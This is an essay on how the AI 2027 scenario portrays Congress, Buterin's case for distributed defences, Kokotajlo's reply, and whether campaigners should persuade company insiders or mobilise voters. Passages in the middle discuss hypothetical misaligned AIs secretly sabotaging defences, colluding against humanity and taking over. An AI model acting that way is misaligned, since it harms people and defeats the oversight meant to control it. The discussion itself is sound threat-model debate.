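The elections will matter for AI only if the new Congress acts. Before the vote, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told the newsletter ChinaTalk that politicians in both parties were "still hiding" on AI because they didn't know which way political opinion was moving. He predicted that they would study the results and enter 2027 convinced that they had to act before the next election. The first reactions fit his prediction. Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, said that Democrats must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas.

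Congress issues subpoenas in *AI 2027*, but only after the leak in October 2027, and they don't change anything. A committee that demands documents in early 2027 would have months to learn which systems companies use internally. If that happens, *AI 2027* will have left out an influential actor, but if the hearings produce little except publicity, its portrayal of Congress will have been accurate.

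### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the rest of the world also stays too passive later in the story. In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), he accepts most of the plot for the sake of argument and focuses on the ending in which everyone dies. In that ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

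His main example is the engineered disease that kills most people in 2030. He suggests that better ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it by another factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, within his range of 10 to 20. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a factor of 18 would stop even measles from spreading, but a factor of 10 would not.

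Buterin argues that a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. He also expects software to become easier to defend, because developers could use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. And he wants people to have their own AI systems to warn them when another one is trying to manipulate them.

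These defences require people who have no part in the race ending, including local authorities that run their own security, independent software developers and companies that keep up with the leader. Buterin would therefore support public AI projects, wider access to the technology, a treaty on advanced hardware and more transparency from AI companies. Like Ngo, he distrusts the race with China. His reason is that if a single dominant AI is misaligned, nobody will be able to resist it.

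In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that power will already be too concentrated. He imagines the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their rivals in 2028, although the race ending doesn't describe this. Only the misaligned AIs would then be able to build Buterin's defences, and they would secretly build them badly. The researcher Abram Demski made much the same point in the comments on the post. Yudkowsky asked why, if defence can be relied on to keep pace, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis.

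Others in the discussion gave Buterin more support. Tom Davidson argued that an AI needs years to build the factories and robots for a takeover, so defenders six months behind might still be in time. He took this as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project. Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead during the intelligence explosion. In his grading, he found them closer than that in early 2026, before any such explosion.

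But he also set the condition that at least one of those companies has an AI it can trust. He doubts this will happen, because he expects the necessary safety work to delay a company by more than three months. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, added that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity and share what they gain. A larger cast therefore helps only if some of its members have trustworthy AI. The choice of readers doesn't affect whether anyone can build that in time, which is a technical question.

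Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario of three to five pages, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck when he had to say who builds the defences and when. This is a fair test, and Buterin's essay gives a hint of how he might respond. He admits that protecting everyone from manipulation would be very hard on such a short timetable, and suggests that it may be enough to protect "the direct decision makers", meaning politicians, civil servants and programmers. So although Buterin wants many more people in the story, he gives officials a special role once he accepts its dates.

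### When leaders decide in every case

Even an accurate cast doesn't show readers where to put their effort. As an invented example, suppose the probability that a country's leaders slow AI down is 0.1 without public pressure and 0.6 with it, and the probability of public pressure is 0.4. The table shows the chance of a slowdown, and how it rises if campaigners make public pressure more likely or persuade the leaders directly.

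| Change | Calculation | Chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Pressure becomes likelier, from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Leaders become more willing without pressure, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.36 |

The leaders make the decision in every row, so a scenario that shows them making it would be accurate in all three cases. But the public campaign does more good here than the private persuasion, and a reader who inferred from the cast that only leaders are worth approaching would choose the weaker option.

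The result depends on the size of each change. The campaign raises the chance of pressure by 0.2, while persuasion raises willingness by only 0.1. If both rose by 0.1, persuasion would add 0.06 to the chance of a slowdown and the campaign would add 0.05. So the campaign is the better use of money only if a given sum raises the chance of pressure more than 1.2 times as much as it would raise the leaders' willingness, and nobody has measured either effect.

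*AI 2027* can't supply the missing numbers because it varies the committee's decision but keeps the public pressure the same in both endings. A third branch in which nobody leaks the memo would show how much difference its authors think the pressure makes. If the committee in that branch voted eight to two to carry on, the whistleblower would have changed two votes.

### Persuading insiders or mobilising the public

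In Astral Codex Ten, under the heading "Ten people on the inside", Alexander argues that people inside AI companies would matter in a fast transition. A company's leaders choose how much to prioritise safety, the alignment team has to be skilled enough to achieve it, and ordinary employees can complain or revolt. He therefore opposes campaigns that urge safety-minded people to quit these companies, and is tempted to tell them to join unless they are so talented that they would speed up the technology. He warns that he hasn't checked this advice with experts.

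One drawback of this approach is that everyone who joins also contributes to the race. Insiders may also want to slow down but feel unable to do it alone, as Axios found among company executives and researchers. If so, further persuasion inside the companies will achieve less than it once did, because many people there already accept the argument but lack a rule that also binds their competitors. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he sees some interest among company researchers in a limit on the computing power used for AI research. Employees who want such a limit could help legislators write it.

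Alexander himself sees large benefits in having more people examine companies' plans. He thinks the number would rise from tens to hundreds if companies had to publish safety cases, their detailed arguments that a system is safe. These readers would still be experts, but companies might not publish unless outsiders forced them to.

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book encourages readers to protest, are the best-known advocates of appealing to the public. Public campaigns are expensive and can fail. In June, NDTV Profit reports, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. An AI company helped pay for the campaign to elect Bores, which also makes it harder to separate insiders from the public in this contest.

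Public pressure over AI can also lead politicians to address problems other than misalignment. Voters in 2026 were angry about data centres, and Leicht expects jobs to become an explosive issue once even a small group of workers loses out to AI. He discussed subsidies for hiring young graduates and better data on how companies use AI. Congress could act on both and satisfy many voters without making a misaligned AI any less likely. In the invented example, such pressure would not change the chance of a slowdown.

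Recent legislation suggests that a determined legislator can connect public concern with a specific rule. Scott Wiener wrote the Californian bill SB 1047. An early draft of *AI 2027* gave legislators a part because the bill was expected to succeed. The legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it, so one leader did decide the outcome. Wiener then wrote a narrower law, which the same governor signed. In November voters elected Wiener to Congress, along with Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law who had made his record on regulation central to his campaign. An author who stopped the story at the veto would have concluded that the legislature didn't matter. Still, none of these state laws limits how fast a company can automate its own research, the step Kokotajlo's team fears most.

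Finnveden and Kokotajlo came close to agreeing on how much outside pressure it would take to get OpenAI to adopt safeguards against concentrated power. Kokotajlo had argued that demands from outside experts wouldn't work. Finnveden answered that a few non-profits would achieve little, but that an overwhelming majority of civil society, together with the US government, would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo replied, "OK, fair." The new Congress brings part of the government closer to the voters who are worried about AI. It can summon company heads without the president's consent, but it would need his signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to pass a law based on what it learns.
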